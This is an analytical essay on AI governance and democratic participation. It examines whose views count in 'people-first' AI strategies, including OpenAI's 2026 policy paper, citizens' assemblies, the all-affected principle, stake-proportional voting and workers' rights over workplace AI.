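# Who Counts as "People" in a People-First AI Strategy, and Whether Their Agreement Can Be Gathered

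## What a people-first AI strategy promises and leaves undecided

A people-first AI strategy is a plan in which a company or government says it will develop and use artificial intelligence for the benefit of people. Several companies, governments and unions issued such plans in 2025 and 2026, but the plans share little besides the phrase. Some use "people" to mean everyone on earth, while others mean employees or the citizens of one country. Few explain whether these people will help make decisions or only receive the benefits.

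*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to keep people first* is a detailed example of a people-first AI strategy. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the 13-page paper on 6 April 2026.

### Twenty ideas, three of them about who decides

OpenAI assumes that AI is moving towards superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform the smartest humans, and that small updates to existing policy will not be enough. It compares this transition to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when the United States built labour protections and a safety net for an industrial economy. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reprints long passages of OpenAI's paper, including its three guiding principles: share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and democratise access and agency.

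OpenAI's newsletter of the same day, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists the ideas in two parts. Eleven come under an "open economy" and deal mostly with work and money. They include a national investment fund that pays out to citizens, taxes that fall more on capital, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and affordable access to AI for all. The other nine come under a "resilient society" and deal with safety and oversight, including reporting AI failures and legally limiting how governments use AI.

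Soribel Feliz, a former AI adviser in the US Senate, told Goldman (2026) for *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that she had already heard all of these ideas at the Senate's nine AI policy forums. She said the problem is the gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms to achieve them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was more positive, finding the paper more concrete than OpenAI's earlier documents and singling out auditing and incident reporting as good ideas.

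Three of the twenty bear directly on who decides. Under "worker voice", employees would have formal input into how their employer uses AI. Under "auditing regimes", a network of auditors would examine a narrow set of highly capable models that pose national security risks, both before and after release. Under "mechanisms for public input", OpenAI calls for "structured, representative processes" through which the public would take part in designing and aligning AI systems. Alignment means making a system's behaviour match the goals and values that people intend for it.

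*"People First" Policy Ideas that Complement Each Other* (2026) quotes the fuller wording of that last idea, in which public input is included so that "alignment isn't defined only by engineers or executives behind closed doors". OpenAI proposes to add other people to the engineers and executives who define alignment, rather than replace them. Its summary of the idea doesn't specify how many people would be added, which countries they would come from, or how much weight their views would have against the engineers'.

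### Which people

The paper gives no single answer to who the people are. In the passages that Gardels reprints, it says that superintelligence should benefit "everyone" and that "people everywhere" should be able to use AI in ways that give them influence at work, in markets and in democratic processes. The proposed Public Wealth Fund, however, gives a stake to "every citizen". A ChatGPT user in Nairobi belongs to the first two groups but has no claim on an American fund. If the fund's designers take "citizen" literally, a foreign resident of Ohio whose job AI has replaced has no claim either.

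The same shift occurs in OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, a later statement of the company's priorities, where one sentence refers both to governments serving their "constituents" and to a mission to benefit "all of humanity". A government answers to its constituents at elections, but no government answers to all of humanity in this way.

*The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* (2026), by a university librarian who works outside the United States, argues that the policy language is almost entirely American, referring to US safety nets, agencies and tax arrangements. It also points out that OpenAI's paper names libraries as places where the public can get access to AI but gives them no part in governing it. The same criticism applies to most of the paper's twenty ideas, which treat people as recipients of something, such as a dividend, a shorter week, a training course or cheap access.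 A company could provide all of these benefits without giving people any say in the decisions behind them.

Other bodies use similar phrases for other groups. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, promised a "worker-first" agenda of training and retraining. Three months later the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched its own "workers first" initiative and asked for collective bargaining over the technology. Both meant the same employees but differed on whether those employees should hold any power. The Indian government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include "People First" among seven principles and explain it as human-centred design and human oversight, which are requirements for how a system works and don't specify who gets a vote. The governments that signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025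 wrote of AI "for people and the planet" and included help for developing countries among their aims.

### How OpenAI asked for responses

OpenAI described its ideas as a starting point that others could "build on, refine, challenge, or choose among through the democratic process", and it offered three ways to respond. Anyone could respond by email. Researchers could apply for fellowships and grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in API credits to use OpenAI's models. The company would also hold discussions at a new OpenAI Workshop in Washington, due to open in May. On the day of publication, it hosted an online talk with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues, Joshua Achiam and Adrien Ecoffet, for the OpenAI Forum, which the company describes as a community of 70,000 AI experts and enthusiasts.

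The inbox stayed open for about nine weeks. On 9 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had received more than 400 responses, would accept no more, and was reviewing potential grant recipients. The notice does not include a breakdown of who wrote, a summary of what they wanted, a commitment to publish either, or the names of any grant recipients.

The 400 letters about the paper, though a respectable number, are very weak evidence of public opinion because the writers selected themselves. They had heard of the paper, had time to respond and thought their answers worth sending. Goldman judged that the paper was intended for policymakers in Washington, not for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users. OpenAI therefore did not use the kind of "representative" process for public input that it recommends. That hardly matters for collecting ideas, since the quality of a proposal doesn't depend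 on who sends it. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI later cited the 400 responses as evidence that the public agreed.

Kim (2026), in a commentary on the call for responses, asks how a public invitation relates to "actual influence, selection, and responsibility", setting aside whether OpenAI is sincere. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, and Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, dispute that sincerity by comparing the paper with the company's record of opposing AI safety legislation. Kim's question would still apply if OpenAI had no such record.

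### Five decisions, five different publics

"Having a say in AI" is too vague to argue about. A deployment decision is a choice about whether, when, where or with what default behaviour an AI system goes into use, and different people have a stake in different decisions.

The earliest choice is whether to build a system at all. Developers make that choice, but they need land, electricity and permits for construction, which gives some people who may never use the product real power over it. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* (2026), a hostile reading of the paper by someone who has spent a career in AI, recounts how the New Brunswick city council voted unanimously to cancel a data centre after hundreds of residents filled city hall. It also reports that organised local opposition blocked or delayed about $162 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and June 2025. The residents were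 concerned with their own neighbourhood and electricity bills. They had no say over what the models would do, and a defeated project can move to another town.

The next decision is whether to release a finished system. In November 2025, OpenAI said that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them" (Rediff, 2025). A release puts even people who never use the system at risk, because the system could help an attacker carry out a cyberattack or engineer a pathogen. These potential victims can't be identified beforehand, so they are hard to consult as a group.

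A model's default behaviour on release is how it answers when the user has changed no settings, including what it refuses and how it handles political or religious questions. Developers write these choices down in a model specification, a published document on how their models should behave. OpenAI has acknowledged that "the defaults of a model are powerful" and says it wants the public's help in shaping them. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* objects that a small circle of researchers and executives controls systems that interact with billions of people, while the people most affected have almost no voice. Users can at least adjust some defaults or switch to a competitor, but those options aren't open to a job applicant whose letter a recruiter has run through the model.

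The fourth decision is whether an employer or public agency should use an AI system, and the developer may know nothing about it. In a benefits office, this decision affects caseworkers' work and claimants' lives, and the two groups may want opposite things. A tool that clears a backlog could please claimants but eliminate caseworkers' jobs. The worker-voice idea covers only the caseworkers. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, written by a librarian, says OpenAI's paper contains no plan for people to contest the use of AI in hiring, benefits, education or public administration.

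The last choice is the pace of development, which no single company sets. The November 2025 statement raised the possibility of slowing AI development so that researchers could study systems capable of improving themselves. A more recent essay on OpenAI's website says that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and adds that "broader interventions are required". Pace divides people more sharply than the other choices do. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expects faster drug development but concedes that the economic transition may be very difficult and that the "socioeconomic contract" itself may have to change. Delay would hurt a patient waiting for a treatment, but it may give a mid-career translator several more years of income.

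OpenAI's public-input idea looks narrower than its title suggests. OpenAI describes it in its summary as covering design and alignment, which is mainly the third decision on this list. Even a perfectly representative panel on default behaviour would not affect whether or when the next model gets built.

### Informed, consulted, or deciding

The word "input" also doesn't specify how much power people get. An organisation informs people when it tells them what it has decided or plans to decide. It consults them when it asks for their views but remains free to disregard them. It gives them power to decide when the outcome binds it, through a vote, a veto or an equal seat on the body that decides. Sherry Arnstein set out the classic version of this scale in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a 1969 article about American urban planning. She classed informing and consultation as "tokenism" when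 people have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say.

People are being consulted, rather than deciding, if the organisation may go ahead with its plan even when their answers oppose it. By that test, the inbox of April 2026 was a consultation. So was OpenAI's exercise on default behaviour, in which it gathered views from over 1,000 people worldwide and put the results through internal reviews before changing its model specification. "Formal input" for workers would also be a consultation, unless the employer needed their consent.

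Arnstein's label is a little harsh for some of these cases. Consultation can improve a decision, and a company has fair reasons not to let an unvetted crowd make binding decisions about biological weapons. But describing a consultation in democratic terms would be misleading, because in a democracy the people can overrule those who govern them.

### Standing, measurement, aggregation

An organisation that means to act on what people want must make three choices, which Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, distinguished in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020). The first is standing, or whose views count. The second is measurement, or how to find out what those views are. The third is aggregation, or how to combine them into one result. Baum was writing about proposals to build AI that follows the ethical views of society as a whole, and he objected that society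 has no single view for the AI to follow. He argued that designers cannot leave the three choices to the AI, because it would need the answers before it could begin.

The same three choices arise in any decision about deployment, and they can change the outcome. Suppose a hospital wants to install an AI system that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Of its 100 nurses, 70 are in favour, as are 120 of 300 patients.

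| Who has standing, and how the hospital combines the views | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses only, simple majority | 70% | Install |
| Patients only, simple majority | 40% | Do not install |
| Everyone, one person one vote | 47.5% | Do not install |
| Nurses and patients, each group with half the weight | 55% | Install |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. The wording of the question could also change the figures, since patients would probably answer differently if asked whether they want a machine to record them than if asked whether they want a nurse who looks up from the keyboard. Whoever chose which row to use would decide the outcome, and the hospital could truthfully claim to have listened to people in all four cases.

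Standing is the first of the three questions, because no one can survey people before deciding who counts. It has four competing answers. One gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, wherever they live. Another gives priority to workers and the communities most at risk, because they have the most to lose. A third leaves the matter to citizens, through the governments they elect. The last trusts experts, developers or paying customers, who have the knowledge, the responsibility or the money at stake. Supporters of all four then have to say how many people are enough, whether people with conflicting values can agree on anything, what companies and governments have done with the answers they collected, and how an outsider could check that a promise was kept.

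## The view that everyone affected should have a say, across borders

A ChatGPT user in Nairobi has no vote in American elections and no seat on OpenAI's board, yet OpenAI's choices about ChatGPT's default behaviour affect her whenever she uses it. The broadest answer to who has standing is what political theorists call the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, whatever their nationality.

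Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea that everyone affected should have a say to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all must be approved by all. Many theorists credit its modern form to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Fung and Gray illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Even if every American voter approved, people in the countries with worse storms would have had no say. Releasing a powerful AI model raises the same problem, since the people it might harm could live in any country.

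Dahl wrote about governments, but companies make most of the decisions about AI. Several contributors to the book Fung and Gray edited extend the principle to companies and charities. Without that extension, it would barely apply to OpenAI. People can also have a say without a vote, through a right to speak at a hearing, a union that bargains for them, or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders.

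### Why the principle expands towards everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin made an influential case for taking the principle literally in his 2007 article "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". He starts from the problem that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. Suppose an immigration ministry must decide whether an AI system should screen visa applications. Adopting the system would change the lives of applicants abroad, while refusing it would change nothing for them. Nobody can list the people affected until the ministry has decided, but its decision may depend on who gets a say.

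The ministry could avoid the circularity by including everyone whom either outcome might affect. But then whoever wrote the question would also have chosen the voters. If the ministry had asked whether to share applicants' data with other governments, different people would have had something at stake. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. Almost everyone alive could then vote on almost every decision, and the natural result is a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

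Many of those voters would have no stake in a given question. Goodin replies that including them does no harm, because if people vote purely on their interests, those with no interest will vote at random and make no difference to the outcome. But random votes can change a close result. Suppose 1,000 affected people split 520 to 480, and a million unaffected people each toss a coin. The coin-tossers will typically favour one side by several hundred votes or more, far exceeding the affected group's margin of 40, so the side that most affected people favour will lose about 48% of the time. Goodin's conclusion holds if indifferent people stay at home, as many would, or if each person's say depends on how much that person has at stake.

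He concedes that existing states may make a world electorate politically impossible, that language is a barrier, and that people's limited empathy for strangers might even make the attempt undesirable for now. Dahl was similarly uneasy, and recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

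Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, offers a more usable version. He argues that electorates are based on territory because neighbours usually deal with one another more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty than strangers do. Dealings of this kind justified a shared government, and distance was only a rough proxy for them. Where people now deal with foreigners in the same way, the same reasons support giving those foreigners a vote. If only some of a state's laws affect them in this way, they could vote on those laws alone, much as federations divide subjects between levels of government. This suits AI far better than a world electorate. The user in Nairobi would have a claim to vote on rules about how a model answers her or when its developer may release a dangerous one, but not on American school funding.

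### Who votes on who votes

Suppose OpenAI put ChatGPT's default behaviour to a vote. Someone would first have to decide whether the electorate was ChatGPT's users, all Americans or every adult on earth. Settling that democratically would require another vote, which would need its own electorate, and so on without end. Theorists call this the boundary problem.

In practice, someone ends the regress by choosing the electorate, and those who lose out tend to notice. Arrhenius gives an example in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* of a referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm, where only city residents could vote, although many people drove in regularly from the suburbs. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government spoke for the citizens of Great Britain. As Arrhenius points out, a unionist and an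 Irish nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate.

Frederick Whelan, who wrote the pioneering paper on the problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, and Dahl agreed. Arrhenius disagrees, separating democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal for judging such methods, for example an ideal of fairly distributed power. The regress arises only for someone who relies on the method, because an ideal can identify the right electorate without a vote. Goodin also objects to the alternative of accepting whatever group has been inherited from the past, because it implies that a country in which one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one in which every adult could.

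These replies show that some answers to the question of who belongs can be better than others. But someone still has to apply the ideal and draw up the first list. In AI, that will probably be developers and governments, which have their own interests in the result.

The best-known rival principle would give a say only to those who must obey the rules in question. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with even the most sympathetic version they can build, and would resolve them by treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle. The choice between the two matters here because the rival principle would give no say to a foreign user whom American AI law doesn't bind, however much that law changed the model she uses.

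### The race as a stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, make a cross-border case about the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) reply that agreement among chief executives will not stop the race, because American companies compete with each other within a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument in America against binding regulation is "If we slow down, China wins", and ending the international race would remove that excuse.

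Landemore and Tang think a stag hunt is a better model of such races than the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, a party of hunters can bring down a stag only if every one of them holds his position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but he settles for a hare when he stops trusting the others. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough for safety, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can take by racing alone.

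Some invented payoffs for one country show how the game works.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 3 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing. It should slow down if *p* exceeds three-quarters, so greater trust is enough to change its choice. But if racing against a rival that slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, the country would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however much it trusted the rival.

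Landemore and Tang argue that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their argument depends on how likely that outcome is, and a government that doubts the danger will value the lead more highly. According to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans, President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated. If he meant it, better evidence about the danger would do more to change American policy than better assurance about China.

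Where the stag hunt does hold, players need assurance rather than coercion, and Landemore and Tang say that assurance takes both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun on verification by promising independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to be reassured by them, and rival governments even less.

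Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for choosing ordinary people by lot to help govern AI. Such people would have no share price or national lead to protect, which is an advantage over a company's auditor. But they could not inspect a model themselves, so the assembly would depend on evaluators for its facts, and Beijing would have to trust the evaluators as well as the assembly.

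### What a global assembly would do

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026), published a month before the essay with Tang, sets out a separate plan for a global deliberation. Given several years, Landemore would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She doubts there is time, so she would start by having AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. That consultation could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.

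Participants would then test the draft against one another's arguments in a live online deliberation facilitated by AI systems. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. The United Nations would convene that assembly and make sure that the technology companies that started the process didn't end up owning it.

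Under this plan the assembly would have authority over a document but not over any laboratory, so it could not order a pause. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, or review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Both jobs suit an assembly, which would be too slow to help much during an emergency.

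Landemore admits that the chatbot consultation would have limited legitimacy, because the people who answered might not represent humanity. The models that summarised the answers could also distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found some of them more secular or more individualist than any society on earth. She argues in the consultation's defence that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That precedent is not very reassuring, because American women waited until 1920 for a constitutional right to vote, and Landemore recommends chatbots because there may be only a few years to act. The consultation would also leave AI companies collecting and summarising the public's views on how to govern AI companies,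 which is hard to reconcile with the independence that she and Tang asked for in September. The slower deliberations could repair this if they take place.

### Attempts to build one

Organisers have so far come closer to a global assembly on climate than to one on AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, then being set up, that would focus first on climate and the COP30 talks. In August 2026, Landemore still described a global assembly on AI as something for the UN to convene.

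The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It also wants everyone affected by a community's decision about AI to inform that decision, which is the all-affected principle on a local scale. About thirty organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Ugandan Women in AI. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a campaign group. Two years earlier, *OpenGovHub discussion* (Davies, 2024) announced a Connected by Data event in Washington on five practical proposals for involving citizens from across the world in AI governance.

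The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the UN's AI meetings in Geneva, and followed it with recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. The toolkit may well lead to good discussions, but they could affect international decisions only if a government or UN body agreed to receive the results and respond to them.

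The UN, by contrast, has started with leaders. In July 2026 it launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40-plus members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the commission has no members from civil society or academia. An open letter to Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, objected that state and corporate perspectives alone cannot shape AI governance. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, argues that groups working with vulnerable people hear soonest from those harmed by AI.

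The commission has a practical mandate, such as widening internet access, and cannot make rules. Leaving these groups out therefore doesn't deprive them of formal power, but the commission's members may learn of failures late as a result. Adding the groups would make the commission better informed without making it representative, since the people these groups work with seldom elect them.

Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established, with a G7 meeting where heads of state and technology executives talked while the rest of the world watched. The panel's 40 members come from many regions, but they are researchers with no mandate to speak for the public.

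### Those who cannot speak for themselves

The all-affected principle covers people who could never attend an assembly. Goodin calls future generations "ontologically disenfranchised" because people who do not yet exist cannot vote. He points out that the principle protects interests, so a guardian may act where the person cannot. A good guardian needs to know the person's interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ, so legal guardians are usually people close to the person, such as relatives.

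Democracies already treat children this way, on the unspoken assumption that parents vote partly with their children in mind. Goodin thinks similar arrangements could protect people in the near future tolerably well. The assumption is less reliable for some decisions about AI, since a parent who relies on a chatbot to keep a child busy may be a poor judge of how it should treat children. It is also less reliable for distant generations, because nobody alive today is close to anyone who will be born in 2300.

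*World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a further risk to future people. If a world climate assembly in the early 1970s had concluded that air pollution was urgent but climate change was a long-term problem, later governments could have cited that verdict as a reason to wait. An assembly that tries to speak for future people about AI should therefore expect later assemblies to reopen the question.

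Arrhenius groups animals with minors and future generations, who cannot take part in a democratic process but could be represented by proxies. *The Boundary Problem*, a collection of papers on who belongs to the electorate, has a chapter by Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg on whether AI systems might qualify for membership.

People without internet access can speak for themselves if someone goes to ask them. The UN's telecommunications agency estimates that there are 2.2 billion of them, and a consultation through chatbots would miss nearly all of them. In-person assemblies, which both Landemore and the Citizens' Track want, could reach them at a much higher cost. Paying for their travel and interpreters would be better than appointing a proxy to speak for them.

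### No global public, no power, no enforcement

Some critics doubt that humanity is the kind of group that can govern itself. In a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, the political theorist Anna Stilz argues that self-determination begins with people who share values and priorities. Giving influence to affected outsiders who don't share these could undermine the group's control of its own affairs. On a global scale, she adds, people might lack the information and media they need to use their voice, and a small people such as the Navajo could be outvoted.

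Melissa Williams, another contributor, replies in part that people in different countries can form a political body on purpose, for instance because climate change threatens them all. Landemore would report the results of her consultation by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy and an African or Indian emphasis on development both stay visible. Stilz's objection is strong against a world referendum but weaker against an advisory assembly, which could not overrule the Navajo or anyone else.

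States' reluctance is harder to answer. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told the Geneva summit that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible", and a senior official of the telecommunications agency said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present climate. Eunews reports that Washington and Beijing both pushed back against Amodei's proposal in September. Even Amodei would let democratic countries slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows.

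Landemore answers that a state that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. But states and companies control the chips and the research, so this penalty would require the very coalition that critics say will never form. The argument she makes with Tang is stronger on this point, because governments would have to believe a witness but not hand over any authority to it, although they would still have to let evaluators into their companies.

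Enforcement remains a gap, and Williams doubts that the all-affected principle can fill it. She argues that the principle can show that a decision lacks legitimacy but offers no guidance on creating a power that can make binding decisions. Landemore accepts that no court would enforce her constitution and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate daily but which campaigners and governments still invoke. The declaration took decades to gain that influence. A similar text could shape how people use AI in the long term, but it would probably come too late to set the pace of development over the few years that worry Landemore most.

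## The view that workers and the communities most at risk come first

The all-affected principle determines who should have a say but not how much of one. If an insurer plans to let AI handle its claims, both the clerk who may lose her job and a customer who files one claim in ten years should have a say under the principle. Some people think those more exposed to harm should have more say. They would listen to the clerk first and give her more power over the result.

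Their case rests partly on what the clerk could lose and partly on what she knows. She sees which claims the software gets wrong, often before her managers do. People at risk also tend to have few alternatives, since someone who lives on disability benefits can't switch to another benefits office.

In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues that developers should begin with the people most likely to suffer harm because of their identity, profession or economic position. She expects these people's advice to lead to specific changes that protect everyone else too, though she doesn't claim that they represent everyone. That is plausible when a system makes the same kind of mistake with many people, but less so when groups want opposite things, as the clerk and the customer may.

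She also warns that consulting a random sample of the public can dilute the concerns of the people with the most at stake. For example, if 1% of adults receive a certain benefit, a random sample of 100 adults will include one recipient on average, and about 37% of such samples will include none. Such a panel could discuss the software that decides benefit claims without hearing from anyone who has made one.

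### Advice to developers

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, campaign groups and academics. Its *Guidance for Inclusive AI* advises a developer to decide, before recruiting anyone, why it wants outside views and which changes it would allow. The developer should then look for people who aren't usually invited, with help from organisations those people already trust, because an open call mostly attracts people with ties to the industry. It should read the existing research first, so that participants don't have to explain well-known harms again. If participants identify clear harms, the developer needs a process for reconsidering the project or withdrawing from it.

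The guidance says that "in an ideal world" affected communities would have the authority to reject harmful technologies. For now, the developer decides whether to withdraw.

ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, and SocietyInside wrote the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) after consulting more than 300 people and groups. The framework tells developers to list the people a system affects most and work outwards, instead of starting with shareholders and customers. Developers should place each group on a grid according to how strongly AI affects it and how much influence the group has. Uber drivers, Amazon package workers, heavily policed neighbourhoods and migrants who face automated risk assessments at borders all belong in the high-impact, low-influence corner.

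Under the framework, the developer should involve these groups before it decides that a system is needed. It should pay them for their time, cover travel and childcare, and explain its reasons when it rejects a recommendation. ECNL and SocietyInside also warn that simply adding up votes can let influential groups outweigh marginal ones.

ECNL tested the framework in 2023 and 2024 with the chat platform Discord and with the city of Amsterdam, which was developing "scan bikes" that use image recognition in public spaces. A panel of Amsterdam residents recommended lights and recognisable stickers to make the bikes more visible, and the city added them. This was a real but small change, because the stickers help people recognise that a bike is scanning the street but don't give them a way to stop it. ECNL and SocietyInside say the Discord test influenced several product areas and that the company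 promised to report on changes.

### A say in proportion to the stake

In "Democracy and Proportionality" (2010), the best-known philosophical statement of this view, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much better or worse their life would go under one option than under the other. On their account, people should have equal votes only when their stakes are roughly equal, and someone with no stake should have no power.

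Suppose the insurer has 100 clerks, who all oppose the AI system, and 1,000 customers, who all want it because it would settle claims faster. Each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake, and each clerk has a stake of 5. The table shows how the result changes with each customer's stake.

| Stake of each customer | Clerks' total | Customers' total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 200 | Clerks prevail |
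| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 500 | 600 | Customers prevail |

Under this rule, if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted votes for the system equal the total gains from it, and the weighted votes against it equal the total losses. The system therefore wins only when it does more good than harm overall. Giving each person one equal vote does not guarantee this. In the first row, the customers would win an equal vote by 1,000 to 100, although they would gain 200 and the clerks would lose 500.

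In the last row, the customers prevail because there are so many of them, even though each clerk still has more than eight times as much at stake as each customer. Proportionality therefore does not always protect the people most at risk. Someone who thinks the clerks should win anyway needs a further principle, such as extra weight for severe losses or a veto for anyone who could lose their livelihood.

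The result also depends on whether a customer's stake is set at 0.2 or 0.6. No one can observe that number directly, so whoever assigns it can decide the result while appearing only to measure it. The insurer would have reason to choose the higher figure and the clerks' union the lower one. If people reported their own stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Measuring stakes in money would avoid exaggeration but would understate what poor people can lose, because $500 matters more to someone with no savings.

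### Whom companies hear first

Companies already rank the people who make claims on them, usually without any theory of fairness. In a 1997 article, "Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience", Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood argued that salience, the priority managers give to a group's claims, depends on whether managers think the group has power to impose its will, a legitimate claim and an urgent one. Managers respond at once to a group with all three and give little attention to a group with only one.

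A corporate client that threatens to leave the insurer this month has power and a legitimate, urgent claim. Clerks without a union have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power to press it. Mitchell and his colleagues called such groups "dependent" because they need someone more powerful to take up their cause. When two claims are equally legitimate and urgent, managers hear the more powerful group first. Agle, Mitchell and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld later surveyed the chief executives of 80 large American companies and found that they gave priority to groups they saw as having these attributes.

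The theory describes what managers do without recommending it. A company that used it as a guide would put Uber drivers near the bottom of its list, whereas ECNL's grid is meant to move them to the top. But the grid doesn't give the drivers any power, so they keep their place only as long as managers choose to follow the grid. Labour law and unions do give workers power that managers have to take into account.

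### What OpenAI proposes for workers

OpenAI's April 2026 paper includes "worker voice" among its ideas for an open economy. The passages quoted in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* propose giving workers "a formal way to collaborate with management" so that AI improves job quality and safety and respects labour rights. Workers could also prioritise uses of AI that remove dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks. The paper also proposes limits on harmful uses, such as those that intensify workloads.

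*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that the formal influence OpenAI describes for workers is what a union provides, yet OpenAI's paper never mentions collective bargaining. Workers historically got such influence over management by organising until employers could not proceed without them. The critique also argues that few workers fear losing dangerous or repetitive tasks. They fear losing jobs they value and do well, and choosing which chores to automate first would not address that fear.

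Both objections are fair, although the proposal could still be useful in a workplace with no union, where management may never have asked anyone. Its value depends on what happens when workers say no, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

### Works councils and collective agreements

German law specifies how employers must get workers' agreement to some decisions. Employees in any workplace with five or more permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents them all, including those outside a union. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which covers much workplace AI. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert at the employer's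 expense.

These rights have limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees used it through their own accounts, so the employer could not monitor what they did there. A council also can't veto job cuts, though it can negotiate how the employer makes them and obtain compensation for those who leave. German workers thus have more say over being monitored by software than over being replaced by it, although most would probably consider losing their job the greater harm.

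Collective agreements can go further, because workers can strike for whatever terms they want. Video game performers in SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went on strike for about eleven months, largely over AI, and approved a new agreement in July 2025 with 95% of the vote. A company must now get a performer's consent to use a digital replica of their voice or likeness, and must tell them how it intends to use it. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so an employer can't keep production going by using their replicas to generate new material.

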